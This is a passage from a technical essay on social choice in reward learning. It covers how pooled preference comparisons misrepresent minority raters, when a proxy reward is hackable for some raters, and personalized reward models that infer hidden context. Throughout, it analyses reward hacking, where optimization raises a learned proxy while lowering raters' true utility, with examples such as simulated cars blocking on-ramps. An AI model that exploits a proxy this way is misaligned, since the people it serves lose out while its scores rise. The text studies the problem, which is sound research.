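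Optimization now lowers the average reward. If the reference policy mentions the grant in half of its answers, the average gain over never mentioning it is 0.60. With the penalty for leaving the reference policy set at τ = 1, optimization reduces the mentions to 20% of answers and the gain to 0.24. At τ = 0.25, the chatbot mentions the grant in about one of 257 answers, and the gain is almost zero. The proxy rises throughout, so this is reward hacking if the true reward is the population's average, even though four users in five are better off.

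The verdict also depends on whose utility is averaged. With these stakes, mentioning the grant raises average utility only if low-income students are more than one-eleventh of the population. Suppose they are 20% of the people who will use the chatbot but only 5% of the raters. Mentioning the grant then has an average utility of −0.45 among raters, so even a perfect estimate of that average would favor leaving the grant out, although mentioning it would raise the average utility of users.

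*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the mismatch in terms of the weights on the training data. If the weights maximized average utility, slightly increasing the weight on any one source of comparisons would not raise it further. Ordinary training guarantees only that the effects of such increases cancel on average across sources. In the college example, average utility would rise with more weight on low-income students' comparisons and fall with more weight on high-income students' comparisons.

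### Noisy choices carry some information about strength

People with weak preferences often waver, while those with strong ones rarely do, so real votes should partly reflect how strongly people feel. In this example, the effect is too small to change the majority. If every student chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the option they prefer, high-income students pick the grant information about 27% of the time and low-income students almost always do. The grant information's share of the vote rises from 20% to about 42%. Larger stakes for the low-income students would hardly raise that share, because they already choose it nearly every time.

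Aouad and colleagues give a similar case in which 70% of users gain 1 unit from a response and 30% lose M units. The learned reward favours the response however large M is. They also show that the procedure underweights raters whose choices are more predictable, assuming that utilities are linear in the features of a response and that the differences between responses are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the learned reward points in the direction of a weighted average of raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of responses, where p is the chance that the rater picks the first response in a pair. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.24 for a choice that a rater makes 60% of the time and about 0.01 for one that a rater makes 99% of the time.

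By their formula, the weight on a preference is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a rater's total influence reaches a ceiling instead of vanishing. Their conclusion that the raters who care most are ignored in the limit therefore goes slightly too far. The ceiling is still enough to make the result differ from the average.

### Majorities are not the whole problem

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every comparison, yet the learned reward still gets the order wrong. These errors therefore don't all come from a majority outvoting a minority that has more to lose.

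| Response | Utility to 60% of raters | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%. Response b loses to a but beats c by 90% to 10%, so b has a higher average win rate than a. Most raters lose 7 units if the policy switches from a to b.

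Borda count often favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, besides deliberate safety training, that models can feel like "the safe average". In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either, but strong optimization could enlarge the effect of this small margin.

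Borda count does not always favor compromises. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) treats the query as the hidden context and compares three strategies for answering. One is never the best on any single query but has the highest total utility. Borda count chooses a strategy that ranks first more often instead, because ranks don't show how close the runner-up was in utility.

The result also depends on which responses the developer happens to include. If the developer does not draw pairs uniformly, the learned reward follows the win rate against whatever mixture of responses the raters saw. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

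| Response | Utility to type A | Utility to type B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, the second gets the highest learned reward. At 4%, the first does, because it beats the third more often than the second does. The average utilities are the same in both cases, and more data would not remove the effect. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that adding such copies can change the rewards of other responses, and that giving less weight to crowded groups of responses can prevent this.

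Shirali and colleagues also looked for these effects in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moderately changing how alternatives were sampled changed the Borda winner. This shows that realistic patterns of opinion can produce these effects, but it is weak evidence about chatbots because people were describing their own plans, not choosing a response for everyone, and the researchers selected the question as an illustration.

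### Asking for more than a choice

Regression on numerical ratings does estimate the average. If each rater reports u(a, z) as a number and the reward model minimizes squared error on those numbers, the best score for a response is the mean of its ratings. With enough data, the learned reward therefore converges to ū(a). In the college example, ratings of −1 from 80% of users and +10 from 20% give the correct score of 1.2.

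This works only if raters can report utilities on a shared scale, where 10 means ten times as much as 1 and each number means the same thing from every rater. Ordinary rating forms don't ensure this. Suppose students rate the grant information from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. If high-income students give it a 2 and low-income students give it the maximum of 5, the average is 2.6, below neutral. Because the scale stops at 5, it understates the low-income students' strong preference, much as the percentile did.

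Whitfill and Slocum avoid this limit by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and labelers reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also judge which model they preferred overall. Training on these amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

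That is good evidence that people can report how much different improvements matter to them, but not that one person's numbers are comparable with another's. The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum treat the target as the developer's own preference, not as a fair combination of many people's. They also divide each labeler's values by that labeler's standard deviation. This limits the influence of people who name large sums for everything, but it also removes real differences in how much people have at stake overall. Without the adjustment, wealthier people, such as the high-income students in the college example, could count for more simply because they can pay more.

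Studies of reward-model accuracy don't settle the matter either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, to test regression and Bradley-Terry training on matched data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) says earlier studies found that the two methods performed similarly at around 70 billion parameters. In its own tests, regression did much better across a range of models, though the gap was smaller for stronger ones. But these benchmarks usually check whether a model picks the better of two responses, which it can do well without estimating average utility.

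Two other methods need no numbers from raters. In one, Aouad and colleagues fit a reward that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. If people's deviations from the average are symmetric, the majority always favours the response with the higher average, so the fitted reward ranks responses correctly. In a simulation with artificial copies of real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the college example, where the deviations are lopsided and the majority favours the response with the lower average.

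Echenique and colleagues use response times to help estimate average utility, on the theory that people choose faster when they care more. If all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, an anonymous choice and its timing are enough for the estimate. They tested this on 98 people who chose between money now and more money later. The estimate's cosine similarity to the average of individually fitted preferences reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The improvement is small because choices alone already did well there. Standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times, and the time needed to read two long answers would complicate the measurement.

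Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the average, so identifying it can require extra information. Gölz and colleagues bound how much average utility a method can lose by using comparisons alone.

### Compression as protection

Some people may be glad that ordinary training mutes strong preferences. If 99 raters value a response at +1 and one rater reports −1,000, the average is about −9, so one person decides the outcome. That person may be desperate or may have exaggerated. Under Borda count, one rater in 100 can change a response's score by at most 0.01. Raters then can't gain by inflating a number, though they can still gain by misreporting their rankings.

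Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of users would each gain 100 units from instructions for something harmful and the other 98% would each lose 1. The average gain is 1.02 units, so the average standard ranks the instructions above a refusal. Borda count ranks them below a refusal, because only 2% of comparisons favour them.

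But Borda count rejects the grant information for the same reason, so it cannot distinguish an urgent need from a dangerous wish. An explicit limit on how much any one person's gain can count would do better here. With a limit of 5 units, the grant information still has a positive average, +0.2, while the harmful instructions fall to −0.88. With a limit below 4, the average for the grant information is negative too. The developer would have to choose and defend the limit, whereas how much Borda count compresses large gains depends on which other responses were in the training data.

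## The view that each rater's reward is a candidate true reward

Averaging different people's utilities requires a common scale and a decision about how far one person's large gain may outweigh many small losses. A developer can avoid both by not combining the rewards. Each rater i then has a reward function Rᵢ, which is the utility u(a, z) with z fixed to that rater, and every Rᵢ is a candidate for the true reward. As in the college example, whether a policy hacks the aggregate proxy depends on which rater's reward is treated as the true one.

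This view suits disagreements that come from different values or priorities. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) regard such disagreements as legitimate in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. *Policy Aggregation* also gives each agent its own reward function.

Researchers who distrust a proxy often consider a set of possible true rewards, but they usually have to invent it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst case among all reward functions that have a given correlation, r, with the proxy. The developer picks r, and a smaller value protects against more possibilities but relies less on the proxy. The correlation does not constrain the candidates on behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the set includes rewards that give that behaviour arbitrarily low values and that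 no person holds.

A set of raters' rewards is more natural in this respect, because it comes from the population of raters and doesn't require choosing a radius around the proxy. Each reward in it also represents what an actual person wants.

### No proxy is safe for raters who disagree

A theorem from the first section severely restricts which pairs of rewards in such a set of candidates can be unhackable. When policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank every policy identically) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value). Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies close enough to it.

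The reason is fairly simple for a language model that answers a single prompt. Its policy is a list of probabilities, one for each response, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which shifting probability raises expected reward fastest. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

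Suppose a non-trivial proxy is unhackable for two raters, each of whom cares at least somewhat which policy the developer uses. The theorem implies that the proxy ranks all policies exactly as each rater does, so the two raters must rank them the same way. If two such raters disagree about even one pair of policies, every non-trivial proxy is therefore hackable for at least one of them. A larger dataset or a better voting rule can't change this, because the result covers every reward function the developer could choose.

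Agreeing on policies is also harder than agreeing on responses. Suppose one rater values three responses at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. They would make the same choice between any two of the responses. But the first rater would prefer always getting the middle response to a coin flip between the best and the worst (0.9 against 0.5), while the second would prefer the coin flip (0.5 against 0.1). No non-trivial proxy is unhackable for both of them.

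There is an exception when only finitely many policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has at least one non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it, as with the cleaning robot that could only choose which rooms to clean. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about errors in an agent's model of its environment, corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. For example, three policies that mention the Pell Grant in 10%, 50% and 90% of answers lie on one line. Any reward rises, falls or stays constant along that line, so two non-trivial rewards that rank the policies differently must rank them in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable. The paper treats the correction as minor, but the policies always lie on one line when the behaviour is something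 a chatbot either shows or doesn't.

More importantly for a group of raters, the exception guarantees a safe proxy for only one reward at a time. If two raters disagree about whether A or B is better but both rank C last, a proxy that scores A and B equally and C lower is unhackable for both, provided the policy must always give the same response. In other cases no such proxy exists, as the next example shows.

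### How most raters can lose

Suppose a user asks a medical question. Response A answers it directly, B answers it with warnings, and C declines to answer. Three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C. The other two think the direct answer is dangerous and rank the responses B, C, A. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, the win rates are as follows, with each response tying against itself.

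| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, but B has the highest Borda count and therefore the highest learned reward. The fitted Bradley-Terry model puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's and A's about 1.24 above C's. It therefore predicts that B will beat A about 58% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time in the training data. Moving the policy from A to B raises the learned reward but gives 60% of raters a response they like less.

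Whether this move raises average utility depends on how strong each rater's preference is. If we treat each rater's reward as a candidate true reward, we need only the raters' rankings to judge whether the proxy is hackable. It is hackable for the three raters who prefer A.

No other proxy would have been safe for all five raters, even if the policy must always give the same response. The raters disagree about A and B, and about A and C, so a safe proxy would have to score A the same as B and the same as C. All three responses would then have the same score, and the proxy would be trivial, even though all the raters agree that B is better than C.

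The losing share can be much larger than 60%. Suppose there are k different refusals like C, and a share q of raters rank A first, B second and the refusals last. The rest rank B first and A below every refusal. Leaving out the ties with itself, which are the same for both, A's win rates add up to q + kq and B's add up to (1 − q) + k. B therefore has the higher Borda count whenever

q < (k + 1) / (k + 2).

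The share of raters who lose when the policy moves from A to B can be just under two-thirds with one refusal in the comparisons, four-fifths with three and nine-tenths with eight. This is a constructed worst case, since it needs a minority of raters who prefer any refusal to the direct answer. But language models do produce many versions of the same refusal, and each extra version helps B more than A, because every rater prefers B to that version and only a share q prefer A to it.

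The losing share can't reach 100%. If every rater prefers A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every other response and beats B directly, so A has the higher Borda count.

### Hacking or compromise

One objection is that, under this view, every compromise counts as hacking. If the developer had chosen a proxy that favours A, the two cautious raters would have lost instead. A group with different tastes can settle on a dish that is not everyone's favourite without anyone gaming the choice.

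The objection is right that the label "hackable" can't separate good proxies from bad ones. Real groups always disagree about something, so every useful proxy is hackable for somebody. The theorem does establish that no single reward can protect everyone from loss. A developer then needs to know how many people lose, how much they lose, and whether those losses were avoidable.

Skalse and colleagues suggest less strict versions of their definition. One would ignore reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some ε, and another would count how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the ε version for models of an environment rather than for rewards. In that version, a reversal counts only if both sides disagree by more than ε.

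The medical example shows how such measures can differ. Suppose the three raters in the majority value A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, and the two in the minority value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. The reference policy gives each response equally often, and τ is again the strength of the penalty for deviating from that policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Value to each majority rater | Value to each minority rater |
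|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| τ = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| τ = 0.5 | 34% | 63% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| τ = 0.25 | 23% | 77% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| τ = 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.95 |

At first all five raters gain, because the policy drops the refusals. With stronger optimization it also replaces A with B, which lowers the value for the majority of three while the other two continue to gain. Skalse and colleagues describe the majority's pattern, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy and then drops, as typical of reward hacking.

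The share of raters who are worse off than under the reference policy is 0% for most of the table and 60% at τ = 0.1. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the loss, which is only about 0.04 here. If the reference policy had given A nearly every time, the same final policy would still leave 60% of raters worse off, but each of them would lose about 0.57. If the majority valued B at 0.6 instead of 0.4, even a policy that always gave B would leave nobody worse off than under the reference policy in the table.

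A developer could also use a baseline other than the reference policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an AI agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. They argue that a threshold alone is too crude, since a robot that knocks over a vase does harm but causes no catastrophe. They therefore measure how far performance falls from the no-deployment baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Their definition concerns one designer's preferences, but a developer could apply the same idea to each rater. A rater who dislikes the new chatbot may still be better off with it than with no chatbot.

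*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a more demanding baseline, the policy with the highest average utility. A person's loss is the value they would have got from that policy minus the value they get from the trained one. In the earlier college example, the best policy by this standard always mentions the Pell Grant. If the trained policy never mentions it, each low-income student loses 10 units and each high-income student gains 1. This measure shows whom the proxy's errors harm, but it again requires averaging utilities across people, and so a shared scale.

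We can check whether another policy would be better for every rater without choosing a scale for their rewards. At τ = 1, the policy in the table still refuses in 11% of cases. All five raters would prefer B to those refusals, so the refusals are not a compromise that helps some raters at the expense of others. No policy is better for everyone than always giving B, because any change would hurt the two raters who like B best.

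### When everyone loses

A proxy reward that is linear in fixed features of the response is sometimes higher after a change that every rater dislikes. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen when the linear reward is fitted with the Bradley-Terry model or with any of a broad family of similar methods. It never happens with Borda count.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the example behind the proof in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Each response has two features. The larger group of raters wants more of both, while the smaller group wants less of the first and doesn't care about the second. Response a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0), so the larger group ranks them a, b, c and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a. The raters split in the same proportion on every pair, and the best-fitting reward puts b exactly halfway between a and c.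 A linear reward can put b there only if it gives the second feature no weight.

We then add a near-copy of each response, which hardly changes the fit. The near-copy of c has features (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers it to c because its two features add up to more than zero, and the smaller group prefers it because it has less of the first feature. The learned reward depends only on the first feature, so it ranks the near-copy below c. A policy that moves from the near-copy to c therefore increases the learned reward while making the result worse for every rater.

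A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the network's parameters. Their intuition is that a reward model has limited capacity to fit comparisons. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have more influence on the fit, so the model can get a tiny difference backwards even if everyone agrees about it.

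They recover the guarantee for linear rewards under idealized conditions, in which the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. This suggests that choosing the comparisons carefully could help. Another option is to change the fitting method. Ge and colleagues design a voting rule for linear rewards that never overrides a unanimous preference, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that overrides fewer unanimous preferences than the Bradley-Terry model does. These results don't establish how often production reward models make the error.

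Unanimity is also a weak safeguard for a large population. If each rater has a 1% chance of preferring the response that nearly everyone else dislikes, a hundred raters will be unanimous about 37% of the time, but a thousand almost never will be. Hollender and Kraiczy note this problem and instead apply their results to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each principle as a voter.

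### Whose proxy the aggregate is

The more forgiving definition of hacking in the first section covers only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this condition to exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. If a developer optimized the exact negative of the true reward, the true reward would fall, but calling this hacking would be odd.

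One of their examples is a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When they optimized it, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved quickly while other cars waited indefinitely. They found that optimizing a proxy failed in the same way with language models. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.4, and a policy optimized without a penalty fell to 9.2. With a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best results were 16.8 to 16.9. The "true reward" in that experiment was a larger reward model, so one model represented all raters.

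We can apply the definition of hacking to each rater separately. If the aggregate correlates positively with a rater's reward, and optimizing it leaves that reward lower than under the reference policy, the rater has been harmed by hacking. If the correlation is zero or negative, the aggregate was never a proxy for that rater's reward. The rater's loss is then due to misrepresentation, because the developer optimized something that did not reflect the rater's interests.

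In the medical example, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.68 with the majority's reward and 0.19 with the minority's, so it is a better proxy for the majority, who nevertheless end up losing. It reflects their strong dislike of refusals but gets their preference between A and B wrong, and this error matters once the refusals are gone. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the outcome at τ = 0.1 is hacking for the majority.

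The college example is different. With only two responses, the aggregate has a correlation of +1 with the high-income students' reward and −1 with the low-income students'. The low-income students lose because the aggregate misrepresents their reward.

The distinction affects what a developer can do about the loss. The formula for the optimized policy implies that a very small amount of optimization changes a rater's expected reward in proportion to that reward's covariance with the proxy under the reference policy. If the covariance is positive, the first steps help the rater, so stopping early or raising the penalty can preserve a gain. The rater loses from the first step if the covariance is negative. A stronger penalty then makes the loss smaller, but only a different reward or a separate policy for that rater can turn it into a gain.

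Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the penalty needed to rule out hacking grows as the correlation falls. A developer who uses the same penalty for every rater must therefore either make it large enough for the raters whom the proxy fits worst, and give up gains for the others, or leave the worst-fitted raters without a guarantee.

A set defined by correlation can also leave out the rewards of the people it should protect. In the medical example, exactly two rewards have a correlation of 0.68 with the proxy, ignoring changes of scale and constant shifts. One is the majority's. No rater holds the other, which values B at 1, A at 0.04 and C at 0, so the set excludes the minority's reward.

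Correlation is still a crude way to decide whether a proxy represents somebody. A correlation of 0.01 is positive, but few people would feel represented by such a proxy. The correlation also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 kinds of question with two equally likely answers each, and a student agrees with the aggregate on 99 of them and cares equally about all 100. The correlation is 0.98 even if the one they disagree on is about the Pell Grant. A developer who looks only at the overall correlation would find neither hacking nor misrepresentation, so it makes sense to calculate it for each topic too. This also requires each rater's own reward, which the pooled comparisons do not contain.

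### Who belongs in the set

Taking the candidates from the population removes the need to choose a radius, but somebody still has to decide which people to include. That decision matters more here than under averaging, because one unusual person among a thousand barely changes most averages but is enough to make a proxy hackable under somebody's reward or to break unanimity.

Mistaken raters are the easiest case. Siththaranjan and colleagues count momentary errors as hidden context, so a set with one candidate for every context would include the reward of a rater who missed a false statement. That rater presumably doesn't want false statements. The candidate should reflect what the rater wants after seeing the relevant facts, which a developer can find out by pointing out the error and asking again. If the rater's preference stays the same, continuing to call it a mistake is risky, because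 a developer could use that label to remove any inconvenient opinion.

Malicious raters are a harder case because their rewards can be sincere. Someone who wants working instructions for a poison does lose when the model refuses. Excluding that reward because it would harm other people is a moral judgment, which can't come from preference data. A developer could instead keep the rater's other preferences and exclude only those that concern harming others. This is fairer to the rater, who may have ordinary views about everything else, but it requires the same moral judgment.

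Some raters may also misreport what they want, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary preference learning gives them a reason to. In the medical example, suppose two of the three raters who like direct answers falsely rank the refusal above the answer with warnings. B's Borda count falls from 0.633 to 0.5, while A's stays at 0.567, so A, the answer they prefer, now has the highest learned reward. Anyone who built the set from these reports would wrongly record two raters as preferring a refusal to a careful answer.

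An unrepresentative pool of raters does less damage to the set than to an average. In the earlier case, low-income students were 20% of users but only 5% of raters, so the average was wrong, but the set would still include their reward. But the shares matter again if a developer counts how many people are worse off. And if the pool has no low-income raters, the proxy can look safe under every candidate reward and still harm every low-income user.

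Current reward models appear to serve some groups badly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models aligned poorly with several groups and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and prompting them to take a group's perspective did not fully correct this. We can't tell from this result whether those groups were missing from the raters or present but outvoted. Recruiting raters from those groups would help if they were missing, but if they were outvoted, the existing data would have to be used differently.

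Recruiting more users would still leave out people who are affected by the model but never use it, such as a patient whose doctor consults it or a person someone else asks it about. Their rewards seem to qualify as candidates just as much as the raters' do, but nobody asks them to compare two responses.

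## The view that the true reward depends on context the model does not see

A person's reward often changes from one conversation to the next, but a set with one reward per rater assumes that it stays the same. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. Listing this user as two candidates would be odd, because the user would agree at any time that a driver needs short answers.

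On this view there is one true reward, the function u(a, z) from the first section, which depends on the response a and on circumstances z that the reward model does not see. Raters disagree because they judge under different values of z, and much of the disagreement should disappear once the reward model receives z. A policy hacks the aggregate proxy if it scores higher on the proxy while giving people worse responses for their actual circumstances.

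The college example fits this view well. A high-income student would want to hear about the Pell Grant if their family lost its money, and a low-income student can accept that a rich classmate doesn't need to hear about it. Both can agree that the chatbot should mention the grant to students who may qualify. Their comparisons conflict only because income is not an input to the reward model.

We could write any disagreement as a single function if the hidden context z could include the rater's name, so the view is a substantive claim only if raters would accept the same function after seeing the circumstances. One prompt in the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response suggests some, and the other says physical discipline is not acceptable. A rater who prefers the second response on moral grounds presumably doesn't want other pet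 owners to get the first, even if those owners would like it. Learning more about the user won't settle this kind of disagreement.

### Which hidden contexts define a true reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context: facts the rater can observe but the model can't, different objectives in different parts of the data, differences between people, and irrational or noisy choice. They treat all four the same way mathematically, but the sources differ in whether anyone should judge a policy by u(·, z), the reward with z held fixed.

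Their example of an unobserved fact is the date. If somebody asks what to plant this weekend, a good answer in April may be a bad one in October, so the reward for April is a true reward in April. The date can also affect the rater without changing the value of the answer. For example, a rater might mark every joke down on Monday mornings, though the jokes are worth as much then as on any other day. As with mistaken raters in the previous section, the test is whether the rater would stand by the choice after learning what had influenced it.

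Different objectives arise when developers ask some raters to judge helpfulness and others to judge harmlessness, then pool the labels, as in an Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues use. Here z is the instruction the rater received. A rater told to judge helpfulness may rank a working recipe for a poison above a refusal. The developer doesn't want to judge the policy by helpfulness alone, so the helpfulness reward is only one part of a true reward, and somebody still has to decide how to combine the parts.

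A rater's identity is a better candidate for the context that determines the true reward. If a person has a stable reward and the policy lowers it, that person is worse off by their own standards. But raters can also differ in stable ways that have little to do with what they want. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiles an annotator who judged whether one sentence follows from another. This annotator accepts only clear paraphrases and direct consequences, and answers "neutral" whenever the meaning is unclear. The profile may help predict the annotator's labels, but it describes a standard of evidence. Someone who rates chatbots could have similar habits, such as never calling a response "much better". A rater's identity therefore plausibly determines a true reward, once the developer has separated the rater's preferences from such habits.

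A passing error does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent noisy choice as

u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a),

where μ(a) is the person's underlying utility for response a and z(a) is a fresh random error. Suppose μ is 1.0 for an accurate answer and 0.6 for one with a false date, and the errors happen to be −0.3 and +0.4. The person then picks the false answer, by 1.0 to 0.7. Holding z fixed would turn that slip into a permanent preference for the false date, whereas the true reward is μ.

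Haste can cause a reader to make an error, such as overlooking a false sentence, but it can also give the reader a real need, at least for the moment, for two sentences instead of ten.

### Two raters answering different questions

Some hidden context is the rater's reading of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a HelpSteer2 prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program. One response is a speech in character that describes the server as robust and scalable. The other agrees to pretend, then prints "postgres=#", the text a PostgreSQL command line displays when it is ready for a command, followed by "Now what?"

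A rater who expects role play may prefer the speech, while one who wants to practise database commands may prefer the simulated command line. Neither has made a mistake, and they may have the same values, but they are judging the responses for different purposes.

Suppose 60% of people want the command line and 40% want the speech. The right response has a utility of 1 for each person, and the wrong one has a utility of 0. A third response asks which they want. This leads to the right response, but the lost time reduces the utility by 0.1. Asking therefore has an average utility of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the command line and 0.4 for the speech.

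Pooled comparisons still favour the command line. Each rater has one reading in mind and ranks the response that fits it first, the clarifying question second and the other response last. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, the Borda counts are 0.567 for the command line, 0.500 for the question and 0.433 for the speech. With these three responses, the one that fits the majority's reading always ranks above the question, however small the majority and however minor the inconvenience of being asked. Raters could avoid this by judging the whole conversation after the user has replied.

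Evaluation can also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues found examples in an existing benchmark where AI judges unduly penalised a model for asking the user to clarify an underspecified prompt. A model trained to ask such questions may therefore score lower.

### Supplying the missing context

Questions take up users' time, so a model should ask only the useful ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies this problem for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features of their movements. The method uses statistical patterns in the teaching data to find features the person left underspecified, then directs further comparisons at them. For example, if no laptop was on the table during teaching, the data can't show how far from a laptop the robot should carry a cup of coffee. Similarly, a chatbot could ask about a prompt only when the prompt's plausible readings call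 for different answers.

The labelling instruction is easier to record, because the developer wrote it. The reward model can take the instruction as an extra input, or the developer can train a separate reward model for each objective. But users' prompts don't come with a labelling instruction, so during optimization the developer must choose which instruction applies to each prompt, or how much weight to give each instruction.

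Facts about the user also help, but in one test the gains were modest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to predict the choices of people in PRISM. It was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the person, 63.3% with demographic details, and 64.2% with the person's own written instructions for how the AI should behave. Adding the person's stated priorities and an inferred description of the person to these instructions raised accuracy to 66.2%.

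Reward models also usually don't see the user's criteria for a question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,830 questions with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Without the list, the best reward model picked the answer that followed it 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

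Even these figures may be somewhat too high, because a model could sometimes pick the right answer on general quality alone. People rated the helpfulness of the rejected answers at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

### Reward models that infer the user

Developers rarely have such lists, so many personalized reward models infer z from a person's earlier choices. An influential early method is variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network reads several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution q over a vector z, which summarises that person's preferences. The reward model then takes z as an input along with the prompt and response, and predicts choices by the Bradley-Terry formula.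 Training maximizes

the average log-probability of the person's choices given z − β × KL(q, p),

where p is a fixed starting distribution for z and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help prediction. The method needs no personal information about raters, only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated types of user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who chose the more honest response. The method predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for a single reward. They had removed the pairs on which both types agreed, so a single reward could hardly do better than guessing. In simulated robot tasks, they selected the comparisons that would reveal the most about z, and the robots performed equally well with half as many questions.

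But the reward model can learn to ignore z. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that with four simulated types of user, the encoder gave everyone nearly the same z at every penalty strength they tried. The reward model's accuracy was 57.1%, no better than the 57.4% of a single reward. For each rater, they then added an imaginary one who makes the reverse choice in every comparison, and trained the encoder to give the two raters opposite average values of z. This raised accuracy to 62.2%.

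Putting past comparisons into the prompt has a similar weakness. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, reversed the labels on these comparisons so that they described a person with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models used the examples in some way, but apparently not the labels showing which response the person had preferred.

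Their own method, P-TTT, stores each comparison in a small set of the model's weights, W, by adding

η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

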